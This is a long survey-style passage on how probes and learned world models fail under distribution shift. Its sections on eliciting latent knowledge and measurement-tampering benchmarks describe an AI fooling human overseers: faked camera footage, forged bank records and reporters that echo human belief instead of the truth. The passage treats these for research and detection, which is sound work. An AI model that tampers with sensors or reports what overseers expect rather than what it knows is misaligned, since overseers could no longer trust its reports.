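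The BasinLens method fits a statistical model to the scores found so far. It then considers untested states with a high or uncertain predicted score, along with states that differ in only one coordinate from the worst ones already found. It found a state with a score of at least 1.60 in 54.7% of runs. A standard search using only the statistical model did so in 40.6%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.061). Random testing did so in 10.9%, so checking 64 random starting states would usually have missed failures that score this high.

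A search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores will partly select for chance, so Shi and colleagues retested the states they found with new seeds. In a smaller set of starting states, the selected ones averaged 1.311, modestly higher than the 1.186 for the environment's default start. Nearby states gave stronger evidence. On a third set, the researchers moved one coordinate at a time to an adjacent value. The average score was 1.252 around the worst states, 0.608 around middling ones and 0.546 around random ones, so these failures occupy regions rather than isolated points.

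Such a search gives a lower bound on the worst-case divergence over the stated set of starting states. It can't rule out a worse case unless it tests every state in the set, and it doesn't estimate how often a robot would encounter the bad ones.

The clearest case comes from TwoRooms, a navigation task. Changing only the agent's starting point raised the forecast error for its position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. The probe's error rose only from 1.13 to 1.66 pixels, so Shi and colleagues conclude that readout error alone doesn't explain the failure. But they measured the probe's error on encoded latents and the forecast error on predicted ones. They acknowledge in an appendix that accuracy on encoded latents doesn't prove that the probe is accurate on every latent the model predicts. They therefore attribute the LeWM failures to the model and probe together.

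Other evidence does point to the dynamics model in this case. When each predicted latent was matched to the most similar real frame, the later predictions from the bad starting point all matched nearly the same early frame, as if the agent had stopped moving. The paper also reports failures in DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of a fixed, pretrained image encoder. This test compared features without a state probe. In 92 of 900 arrangements of a wall with an opening, the real agent went through the opening while the predicted agent stayed on its original side.

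Shi and colleagues compared planning with LeWM's predictions to planning with the real simulator. The simulator's advantage, measured as a fraction of the block's initial distance to the goal, was 0.44 from starting states with high prediction error, 0.47 from those with middling error and 0.33 from random ones. Planning with the model was poor from all three kinds of state, so high prediction error wasn't a good indicator of where using the model would hurt planning most.

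### Changing how the scene looks

Searching over starting positions does not change the scene's appearance. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) present *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform that can also change colours, shapes and sizes. They used it to test planning on PushT with LeWM, DINO-WM and PLDM. Like LeWM, PLDM learns its encoder and dynamics model together.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
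|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Background colour | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Agent colour | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Agent shape | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| Block size | 20.0% | 18.0% | 16.0% |

A new background colour changes nothing about where the objects are or how they move, so the best plan stays the same. LeWM and PLDM nevertheless lost almost all their success. DINO-WM's smaller losses are hard to interpret because it started at only 20%. (In the main comparison, which used a different set-up, LeWM reached 94% and DINO-WM 92%.)

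It is unclear from the table whether the encoder lost the positions or kept them in latents that the dynamics model handles badly. Comparing probes fitted before and after the change, as Ruiz and colleagues did for a robot-control model, would help distinguish the two.

Maes and colleagues also found that prediction errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even under strong shifts. They infer that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, cause most failures. Another explanation is that total error is the wrong quantity to measure. An error that moves all the candidate plans' latents in the same direction may not change their ranking, while a much smaller error can swap the best two.

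### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force law

A model can also predict well without using the variables that a physicist would. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for this with an *inductive-bias probe*, which measures what a trained model tends to learn from new data rather than whether a state can be decoded from its latents. The experimenter chooses a candidate description of the world's state, creates small datasets whose answers depend only on that state, and trains the model a little further on each. If the model's latents are organized around the state, then after a few examples it should give similar answers for inputs that share a state and different answers where the state differs.

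"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (Vafa et al., 2025) describes a transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained on simulated planetary orbits. The model predicted the planets' future positions accurately. It was then trained further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which in Newton's theory is proportional to the product of the planet's and star's masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula that best fitted the model's force predictions was nonsensical, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The paper concludes that the model had learned heuristics specific to its original task instead of Newtonian mechanics.

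Despite this result, the latents may still have contained information about force, since further training on a small dataset can fail to find it. But a model doesn't need a force law to predict an orbit. A planet circling a single star follows an ellipse, as Kepler found before Newton explained why, so a model can fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue along it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) build their reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, on this distinction. They had the transformer predict continuous coordinates instead of the earlier model's discrete tokens, and they added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would accumulate less in long forecasts. With these two changes, the model learned to fit ellipses. They then restricted its attention to the most recent positions, which left it too little history to fit a whole orbit, and the model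 developed latents that represented the forces. The nonsensical law therefore resulted from particular design choices rather than a general limit of transformers.

Accuracy in predicting ordinary orbits can't show whether a model has learned the ellipse or the force law, just as accuracy on the original photographs couldn't show whether a detector was responding to birds or to water. The two give different predictions if a second large planet disturbs the orbit, because the path is no longer an exact ellipse while the force law still applies to each pair of bodies. The remedy, restricting attention to the recent past, also depended on outside knowledge. It works for planets because their current positions and velocities determine what happens next, but it would hurt a model that had to remember an object now hidden from view.

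### When the data carry less information

All these comparisons rely on scores whose meaning can change with the data. Garg's floor and ceiling, introduced earlier, allow for this. The experimenter specifies in advance which simple part of the input sets the floor, and the corrected score is the share of the gap up to the ceiling that the probe recovers:

share = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

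In his experiment with small transformers that combine the results of several studies, the floor used only the amount of measurement noise in each study:

| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe R-squared | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share recovered | 78% | 82% |

The probe's score fell by more than a third, but the gap between floor and ceiling fell by more than half, from 0.81 to 0.38. The gap can shrink because the floor rises, as happens when the target comes to depend mostly on the simple part of the input, or because the ceiling falls, as happens when the rest of the input becomes less informative. Here the falling ceiling accounts for most of the change.

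The probe's share stayed steady under the shift, but the error in the transformers' final answers rose 12- to 15-fold. Before the shift, their error was within 3% of that of an ideal method that is told the true variation between studies. Under the shift, it was 2.1 to 2.6 times as large as the ideal method's. Some of this gap may come from lost information, because the transformers have to infer the variation. The probe's share doesn't measure how well the later layers used what the probe found.

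Garg could calculate both reference points exactly because he generated the data himself. For other data, researchers have to estimate them by training strong predictors on the inputs. If a predictor misses some of the available information, the estimated ceiling is too low and the share too high. For published probes on language models, Garg instead set the ceiling to 1, which can only lower the share.

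The floor changes how to interpret some well-known results. Othello-GPT is a network trained on the moves of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Researchers had used probes to argue that it represents the state of the board. Garg's floor, based on which player had placed each disc and ignoring all flips, was 80% accurate. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty reached only 74%. When the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player to move, a linear probe reached 99% and recovered 92% of the gap above a similar floor. This second result is much better evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

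Probe results also depend on the range of inputs. When predicting the coordinates of places around the world, a baseline using letter sequences in the names scored 0.61, and probes on Llama-2 models closed 63–77% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. For places within New York City, the baseline scored 0.33 and the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, so they provide no clear evidence of a map at that scale.

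When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave TD-MPC2 and LeWM one image instead of three, the velocity error rose from about 10% to about 130% of the control probe's error. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so the ceiling on decoding velocity fell sharply, and no encoder could have done much better. Their scrambling experiment used an invertible transformation, which leaves the ceiling at 1, so the larger probe errors there must come from the representation or the probe.

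Forecasts also need a baseline, and the simplest, which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider include, is to assume that nothing moves. The rollouts of image-based models approached this baseline as the horizon grew, so a positive LRC can overstate what the dynamics model contributes. The test environments are deterministic, so the starting state and the actions fix everything that follows, and a model given the true state could score 1 at every horizon. TD-MPC2's decline from 97.4% to 83.4% with true-state inputs therefore comes from errors in the learned model, not from missing information.

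## The vault problem, where the concept labels fail too

In the cases so far, people could still get correct labels after the data changed. A gull pasted onto a forest was clearly a waterbird, and a simulator supplied the cart's true position. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which the labels go wrong too.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its main component is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the predicted footage would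 still look perfect.

If the predictor forecasts that footage because of the swap, its internal variables must reflect the swap somehow. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses those variables to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple situations where people are confident of the answer, and hope it will also be right in complicated ones. The reporter is in effect a probe for the concept "the diamond is in the room".

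### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions, and computes what a person who saw them would conclude.

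| Situation | Truth | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Diamond visibly stolen | no | no | no | no |
| Diamond stolen, clumsy false picture | no | no | no | no |
| Diamond stolen, perfect false picture | no | yes | no | yes |

The reporters differ only in the last row, where the human label is wrong. If the developers leave such situations out of training, both reporters fit every label. If 20 of 1,000 training situations belong in the last row, the human simulator agrees with 100% of the labels and the translator with 98%, although the translator is right every time. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) generalise this ambiguity to an impossibility theorem for training on feedback about behaviour in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

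The methods that exposed the earlier failures don't work here because people mislabel the conflict cases. Adding those cases to a test set would make the human simulator look better, and refitting the reporter on them would teach it the wrong answer. A camera stuck on an old frame could produce the last row, so none of this requires a system that is trying to deceive anyone.

### Better labels move the boundary

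One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could discover, and a human operator exploits flaw 9. Observers who think only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 will miss the tampering, but the operator can label it correctly. With the operator's labels, a reporter that copied the observers would make errors in training.

Christiano and colleagues answer that training could instead produce a simulator of a more careful person, one who checks all hundred flaws. This simulator would match the operator's labels but still miss an attack based on transistor physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, but then the reporter could simulate the better-informed people. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may also take much less compute than training one that can explain why they fold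 that way, so for any given amount of compute, the predictor could model things that people still don't understand.

Researchers can test whether a reporter goes beyond its labels on a problem whose answers they know, by withholding some of those answers from the method under test and using them only for scoring. They can't run this test on questions that nobody can answer.

### Several sensors

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets built in this way. Each input has several yes-or-no measurements in place of a camera. The measurements all match the truth in the *trusted* set, but they may not in the larger *untrusted* set, for which the detection methods don't receive the true answers.

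| Task | Trusted examples | Example of successful tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond still in the vault after a short Python program runs? | Programs built from simple actions | The diamond is gone, but other objects or altered functions pass all three checks |
| Will an AI in a story reach its profit target? | Simple stories from a few kinds of prompt | The AI plans to forge the bank's website and transaction records |
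| Does a text meet the condition that triggers three edits? | A restricted set of conditions | Edits triggered by other conditions leave the same traces |
| Is a program correct? | Programs of at most four lines | The program passes every test but is wrong |

In the last task, for example, a program that should add two numbers might return double the first number. It would still pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

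The metric is the AUROC for telling real successes from successful tampering, computed only on inputs whose measurements are all positive. A reporter that only tracked whether all the measurements were positive would give every such input the same score and so have an AUROC of 0.5.

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried several ways of using it to tell real success from tampering. The simplest was to fit a probe on the trusted set. *Probing for evidence of tampering* trained a probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradicted one another, in the hope that it would also detect tampering that made every measurement positive. *Dirtiness probing* trained a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that successful tampering would look stranger than real success. *Exclusion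 fine-tuning* trained the model to predict whether all the measurements would be positive, but left out the untrusted examples where they all were.

On the diamond task, these last three methods had AUROCs of 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89. The paper is inconsistent about how close these scores are to the ceiling set by a probe trained on the true answers. In one passage, every method is well below the ceiling, while in another, four methods almost reach it.

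On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect. Probes fitted on the trusted set, the most natural way to extend the trusted labels, had AUROCs well below 0.5, so they tended to rank successful tampering above real success. On program correctness, no method clearly beat the simple baselines, but the model was also poor at predicting individual test results (an AUROC of 0.77), so it may not have had the information the methods needed.

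The diamond scores may also depend partly on how the programs were generated. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, the scores hardly changed, which suggests that the models mostly relied on patterns unrelated to their knowledge of code. The researchers also used the hidden answers to choose which methods to feature in the paper, and those answers would not be available in the vault.

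Roger and colleagues argue that detecting measurement tampering is easier than the general problem for two reasons. First, a failed attempt may leave evidence, as when a thief hacks one of two cameras and their pictures conflict. Second, sensors normally agree because they all respond to the diamond, but after tampering something else has to produce matching readings, and the predictor's computation might reveal the difference. They call this view quite speculative.

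The first reason seems sound where it applies, but that depends on the sensors. Contradictory measurements are strong evidence of tampering in the diamond and story tasks. In the other two tasks, ordinary mistakes or chance can produce them, and according to the discussion, the methods fail on both tasks. For a general question such as "Is this research plan any good?", there may be no sensors to compare.

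### Language models with deliberate errors

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used a different kind of conflict case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 24 + 31 = 55 and accepts 24 + 31 = 65. They trained eight models separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

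A probe fitted to Alice's prompts could learn to predict either the correct answer or what the model is about to output, because the two always match there. They differ on Bob's prompts. In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, to imitate a situation in which people can check only easy answers.

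They scored each probe by the share it recovered of the gap between a floor and a ceiling, much like Garg's corrected score for R-squared. The floor was the AUROC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling came from a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts. The best method was a logistic regression on activations from pairs of prompts, one ending in "true" and the other in "false". It recovered 89% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful contexts. In the hardest test, where the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, it recovered 75%, for an AUROC a little under 0.8. Results varied by dataset, with only 40% recovered on science questions.

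The model still encoded the truth while giving Bob's answers. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe with correct answers on Bob's own prompts, its AUROC was 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice. Most of the remaining loss arose because a probe trained on Alice's easy questions didn't fully recover that information.

*Contrast-consistent search*, which needs almost no labels, did worse. It looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy examples and 15% when trained on everything. Consistency can't identify the truth by itself, because Bob also rejects whatever contradicts a claim he accepts, so his answers satisfy the condition as well as the correct ones do.

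Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flagged Bob's hard examples with an AUROC of 0.95, using only Alice's easy examples as a reference. It looked for unusual patterns in the probes' outputs across layers. But the name Bob appeared in every example it had to flag and in none of the reference examples, so the detector may have partly detected the effect of the unfamiliar name.

These results are good evidence that a simple probe can follow the truth when the model's output doesn't. They are weaker evidence about the vault, where the alternative to the truth is the human simulator, which follows what a person would believe rather than the model's own output. The models had also learned about the subjects from human text before a little further training added Bob's errors, so their representation of the truth may have been unusually close to human concepts.

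Later experiments also use answers that the researchers know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word with methods that examine the model's internals and with methods that use only its outputs. *MechELK* (2026) uses quirky models as one of its benchmarks and counts how often the elicited answer matches the true one. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what it finds there, instead of fitting an outside probe. None of these approaches can be scored against a correct answer on a question that nobody can answer.

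### Whether the translator is simpler

Some researchers expect ordinary training to favour the direct translator because it only has to find the variables that stand for the diamond, while the human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarizes evidence for a related hope, that models can correct errors in human feedback. The evidence is that neural networks tend to fit simple functions first, and that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than those labels.

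Christiano and colleagues' main counterexample is that the simulator could be simpler than the translator once the predictor is large enough. The simulator needs a model of a person, and that model stays the same size however large the predictor becomes. The translator, however, may have to grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents objects, finding a diamond is easy, but if it represents only atoms or fields, the translator has to build the concept of a diamond out of them.

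Penalizing slow reporters looks more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. But the penalty helps only if the training questions are hard enough that simulating a person takes a lot of computation. Preferring reporters that use early stages of the predictor's computation can also favor the wrong reporter. Suppose a thief first sets what the camera will show and later decides whether to steal the diamond. People's beliefs about the diamond are then determined before whether it is stolen, so a reporter that answers from those beliefs can finish sooner.

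Random label errors are hard to fit, but the human simulator reproduces systematic ones exactly and so gets a lower training loss than the translator. For training to favor the translator, its advantage in simplicity would have to outweigh that difference. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only when people are confident that another is better. They add that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should be tolerable.

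Harris and colleagues tried telling the model how unreliable its evaluator was. In one experiment, a model judged users' answers to simple sums, and its reward for accepting a wrong answer depended on how suggestible the evaluator was said to be. When they described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs failed to improve. The experiment also had an advantage that would be missing in the vault case, because rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it for the less suggestible evaluators.

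The counterexamples show that simplicity doesn't guarantee a translator, but they don't show how often training would produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if it fails in any plausible case, yet they think generalization from easy questions is plausible in practice. For current language models, the quirky results support that optimism. But a simple probe may not need to build a human simulator from scratch, because a model trained on human writing probably already represents what people believe. Roger and colleagues expect "humans think there is a diamond" to be very salient to such models. Truth and human belief could then be equally easy for a probe to read. Marks and Tegmark similarly could not separate truth from "commonly believed" in their data.

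One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* tries to distinguish the human simulator from the translator without using correct labels. It compares two predicted worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a hacked camera hides its theft. The translator can give different answers for the two worlds, while the human simulator has to give the same one. But rewarding different answers could also produce a reporter that reacts to some irrelevant difference between the worlds, and the footage can't show which difference it used.

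## Estimating agreement on new data without labels

In the vault example, nobody can correctly label the cases that matter. In most of the other examples, people could label the new inputs, but labelling takes time and money, while unlabelled inputs are plentiful. Several methods use unlabelled inputs to estimate how well a model will do on them. These methods build on evidence that, across many models, scores on the training distribution predicted scores on shifted data very well, which seems to contradict many of the earlier cases.

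### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted dataset against its accuracy on held-out data from its training distribution. On many datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line. The fit was best after a *probit* transformation, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2).

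| Training data | Shifted test data | R-squared of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) | A new test set collected in the same way | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet (photographs of many kinds of object) | A new test set collected in the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
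| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from new cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from new cameras | 0.536 |

Most models lost accuracy on the shifted data, but the loss was predictable. Changing a CIFAR-10 model's size, training time or amount of training data changed its accuracy on both the original and shifted data, and the two accuracies kept the same linear relationship.

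The trend had clear exceptions even then. In Camelyon17, models classify patches of tissue by whether they contain a tumour, and the shifted images come from a hospital not used in training. Models that were 95% accurate on the original hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation.

Miller and colleagues explain the lines with a simplified model. Each class is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and the shift rescales the clouds and moves them in a random direction. A random direction is almost at right angles to the weights of any linear classifier, so the move barely affects the classifiers, and the rescaling affects them all in the same way. Departures from the line shrink as one over the square root of the number of dimensions. The result no longer holds if someone who knows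 the classifiers chooses the direction, and it also requires the spread of the data to keep its shape. Consistent with the second condition, ordinary Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images gave an R-squared of only 0.44, while noise with the same covariance as the images gave 0.93.

A change in a spurious correlate shifts the data along a direction that the classifier uses, because training has already given the correlate some weight. Such a shift is therefore not much like one in a random direction.

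### Finding the line without labels

A fitted line lets a researcher estimate a model's accuracy on new data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate this line without labels for the new data. Their "agreement" is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, called the match rate here to distinguish it from agreement with concept labels. When the accuracies of neural networks fell on a line, the match rates of pairs of networks also fell on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

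For the new CIFAR-10 test set, the line fitted to the match rates has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on the original distribution has a probit value of 1.645, so its predicted value on the new set is 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to 88.6% accuracy. The line fitted with labels gives 87.9%.

The better of their two methods also uses each network's own match rates on the new data. Its average error was 1.1 percentage points on that test set and 1.3 on the satellite images, but 5.5 on Camelyon17 and 5.0 on the wildlife photographs. A popular alternative based on the networks' confidence had errors of about 12 points on those last two datasets. The match rates on Camelyon17 fit a line poorly, with an R-squared of 0.23, so a researcher could have seen without labels that the estimate was unreliable.

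*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the method to large pretrained models adapted to a task. Language models pretrained on different text and then trained to answer questions fell on the same line. The image results were more mixed. The average error was about 2% of the quantity predicted on a new CIFAR-10 test set but 14–15% on corrupted ImageNet images, even with corruptions excluded where the match rates correlated poorly.

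### When better scores go with worse ones

The trend can also reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The digit's colour partly predicted the answer. Training continued until the networks fitted every label, including some that were wrong. When colour became less predictive, the networks that had been more accurate on the training distribution were still more accurate if few training labels were wrong, but less accurate if many were.

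The same thing happened with over 400 networks trained on satellite images in which the region predicted the label. When networks memorized noisy labels, the two accuracies were inversely related. The relation was positive without label noise. It was also positive, though weaker, when training stopped before the networks had memorized everything. On these datasets, the relation reversed only when both the label noise and the spurious correlation were present.

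To fit a wrong label, a model has to rely on features unrelated to the class. Suppose a linear classifier gives 100 such features a weight of 0.05 each, and a shift lowers each feature by one unit. The total score drops by 5, which flips every positive example that had scored below 5. Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this for shifts that push against the classifier's weights. More data doesn't necessarily help, because at a fixed noise rate it also adds wrong labels to memorize. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear experiments with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on the original distribution and lowered it on the shifted one.

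Concept labels can be noisy too. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can usually fit a few hundred labels exactly, including the wrong ones, unless its designer regularizes it.

### From a trend across models to one latent

A line with an R-squared of 0.99 describes a population of models, often with accuracies spread over a wide range. It is much less useful for choosing between two latents that both score 95%, such as A and B in the waterbird example. If nearly all the models in a study resembled A, the line would fit well, and nobody could tell from B's original score that it was an outlier.

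Match rates don't solve this problem if the models share a mistake. Suppose a researcher trains ten probes that all respond to the background, with independent random error rates of 1% to 10%. Any two of them match equally often on the original and balanced photographs, so their match rates fall exactly on the diagonal and the method predicts no loss of accuracy. The best probe scores about 94% on the original photographs and is estimated to score the same on the balanced set, but its true accuracy there is 50%. Checking the fit of the line would not reveal the error, because the fit is perfect. Baek and colleagues don't claim that the pattern is universal, and they note that no method can work for every shift without further assumptions.

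Concept probes also differ from most of the models in these studies. Baek and colleagues found that the slopes matched for neural networks but not for linear classifiers trained directly on images. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations, so neither result clearly applies to it. Miller and colleagues' closest test used linear probes on CLIP, an image model trained with captions, to predict the ordinary classes of CIFAR-10 and the satellite images. These probes stayed closer to the usual line than models that had no training on the task.

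Some language-model probes fit the trend less well. Poulis et al. and Stacey et al. both found probes that scored similarly on the original data but very differently on new data, a pattern that looks more like Camelyon17 than CIFAR-10.

### Disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, aim for a ceiling on the error of one particular classifier instead of an estimate based on many. Let z be the latent, c the concept, P the old distribution and Q the new one. For any other yes-or-no function h of the input, define the *disagreement discrepancy* as

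Δ(z, h) = (probability that z and h differ on Q) − (probability that z and h differ on P)

If h is the concept itself, these two probabilities are the latent's divergence on the new data and on the old data. It follows that

D(Q) = D(P) + Δ(z, c)

This equation is always true, but nobody can compute the last term without labels for the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg replace c with a *critic*, a classifier trained to agree with the latent on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. The critic represents a possible set of true labels that would be bad for the latent while remaining consistent with what it did on the old data. If the real labels are no worse than the critic, then

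D(Q) ≤ D(P) + Δ(z, critic)

For example, suppose a latent is wrong on 4% of old inputs, and the best critic disagrees with it on 2% of old inputs and 35% of new ones. The discrepancy is 33%, so the ceiling is 4% + 33% = 37%.

To train a critic for a yes-or-no concept, the researcher labels each old input with the latent's prediction and each new input with the opposite of the latent's prediction, then fits a logistic regression to the model's activations. Rosenfeld and Garg train several critics from different starting points and with different settings, keep the one with the largest discrepancy, and measure everything on held-out inputs.

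Because these are sample measurements, the ceiling needs an allowance for chance. With n old inputs, m new inputs and a permitted failure rate of δ, the allowance is

√((n + 4m) × ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

With 1,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 1%, this adds 10.7 points and raises the ceiling in the example from 37% to 47.7%. With 10,000 of each, it adds 3.4 points.

### The condition nobody can check

The guarantee depends on the condition that Δ(z, c) is no greater than Δ(z, critic). That is, from old to new data, the latent's agreement with the true labels must fall no more than its agreement with the best critic found. The critic doesn't have to be right about any particular input.

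Checking the condition directly would require the missing labels. Apart from sampling error, the condition is equivalent to the ceiling being correct. Rosenfeld and Garg later checked it on benchmarks with labels. Leaving out shifts with fewer than 500 test images and models trained by the domain-adversarial methods described below, they could confirm the condition with near certainty for 55.7% of shifts when the critic used all of a network's final features, and for 25.7% when it used only the network's logits, one for each class. The condition may still have held where this strict test failed. Rosenfeld and Garg also propose a rough warning sign that needs no labels. If the critic is slow to learn to agree with the classifier on old data, it may have too few features.

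The choice of features matters a great deal. A very flexible critic can recognize which dataset an input came from, agree with the latent on every old input and disagree on every new one. The ceiling is then close to 100%, which is safe but useless. A critic with too little information may be unable to express what went wrong. Latent B, which responds only to the background, shows this when the photographs change from the original mix to the balanced set:

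| Contents of the activations | Best linear critic | Ceiling before the allowance | True divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and an error-free signal for the bird | Follows the bird | 50% | 50% |
| Background and a bird signal with 5% random errors | Follows the bird signal | 45.5% | 50% |
| Background only | None better than B itself | 5% | 50% |

In the second row, the critic disagrees with B on 9.5% of the original photographs and 50% of the balanced ones, which gives 5% + 40.5%. The first two rows are readout failures, where the critic can use the information that B ignores. The third is a representation failure, which the ceiling does not reveal. The third row is an extreme case, because real activations would normally contain other differences between old and new photographs that a critic could exploit.

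### How often the ceiling held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets, with shifts that included new hospitals, later satellite images, corrupted photographs and drawings in place of photographs. Some networks were trained only on the old data, while others also used unlabelled images from the new distribution. Some of these used *domain-adversarial* training, which penalizes a network if a second classifier can predict from the network's features which distribution an image came from. The table uses figures from the published version of their paper.

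| Method | Held, other training | Held, domain-adversarial | Average error, other training | Average error, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.0% | 3.3% | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Thresholded confidence | 28.9% | 13.3% | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| Discrepancy, all features | 100% | 100% | 28.1 | 19.2 |
| Discrepancy, logits | 98.9% | 75.0% | 14.9 | 9.5 |
| Discrepancy, logits, no sampling allowance | 75.6% | 43.3% | 8.9 | 6.4 |

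A prediction "held" if the true error was no higher than predicted. Average errors are in percentage points. An unbiased estimate would hold about half the time, so the two confidence methods were systematically too optimistic. They also tended to overestimate accuracy most when the true accuracy was low, which is when a warning would be most useful. Rosenfeld and Garg didn't include the match-rate method in this comparison.

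The discrepancy ceiling on logits held in 98.9% of cases that didn't involve domain-adversarial training, which is consistent with the permitted failure rate of 1%, but it was about 15 points too high on average. Part of this excess comes from small test sets. Some had only 68 images, for which the sampling allowance alone is at least 18 points.

A simple safety margin can give some of the same protection. Rosenfeld and Garg fitted a fixed margin for thresholded confidence on all but one dataset and applied it to the remaining one. The adjusted estimate avoided overestimating accuracy in 94.4% of cases, with an average error also close to 15 points. But when it failed, it overestimated accuracy by almost 9 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the discrepancy method.

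They had predicted the failures under domain-adversarial training. A critic with a large discrepancy can also be used to detect new inputs, by labelling an input "new" whenever the critic disagrees with the latent. In the 4% example, this rule is right on 98% of old inputs and 35% of new ones, which gives an accuracy of 66.5% if there are equally many of each. For any discrepancy Δ, the accuracy on such an equal mix is (1 + Δ)/2. Training that makes old and new inputs indistinguishable therefore forces Δ towards zero, and the ceiling falls towards the error on old inputs, whether or not the true error on new inputs has fallen.

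The true error may stay high because similar features needn't have similar meanings. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes that unsupervised domain adaptation methods often align spurious attributes, such as background, gender or colour, instead of the features that determine the label.

### Whether real labels are ever worst-case

Older bounds from domain adaptation theory hold for every classifier in a class at once, and are usually too loose to use. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that these bounds guard against an unrealistic case, in which the new inputs and their labels are chosen to defeat a particular classifier. They point out that accuracy on the new data would then be exactly 0%, and question whether that ever happens. They also cite evidence that a simple function of a network's features can often classify shifted data well,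 so a labelling that is both complicated and maximally damaging is unlikely.

However, accuracy can fall to 0%. One of Wang and colleagues' harmfulness probes flagged none of the requests in HarmBench, although nobody had chosen them to defeat it. This case need not violate the condition, because a critic that agreed with the probe on the training prompts and flagged everything in HarmBench would produce a correct ceiling on error, near 100%. The claim that labels are never worst-case is therefore too strong, but the method can still work without it if the critic disagrees with the probe enough on the new data.

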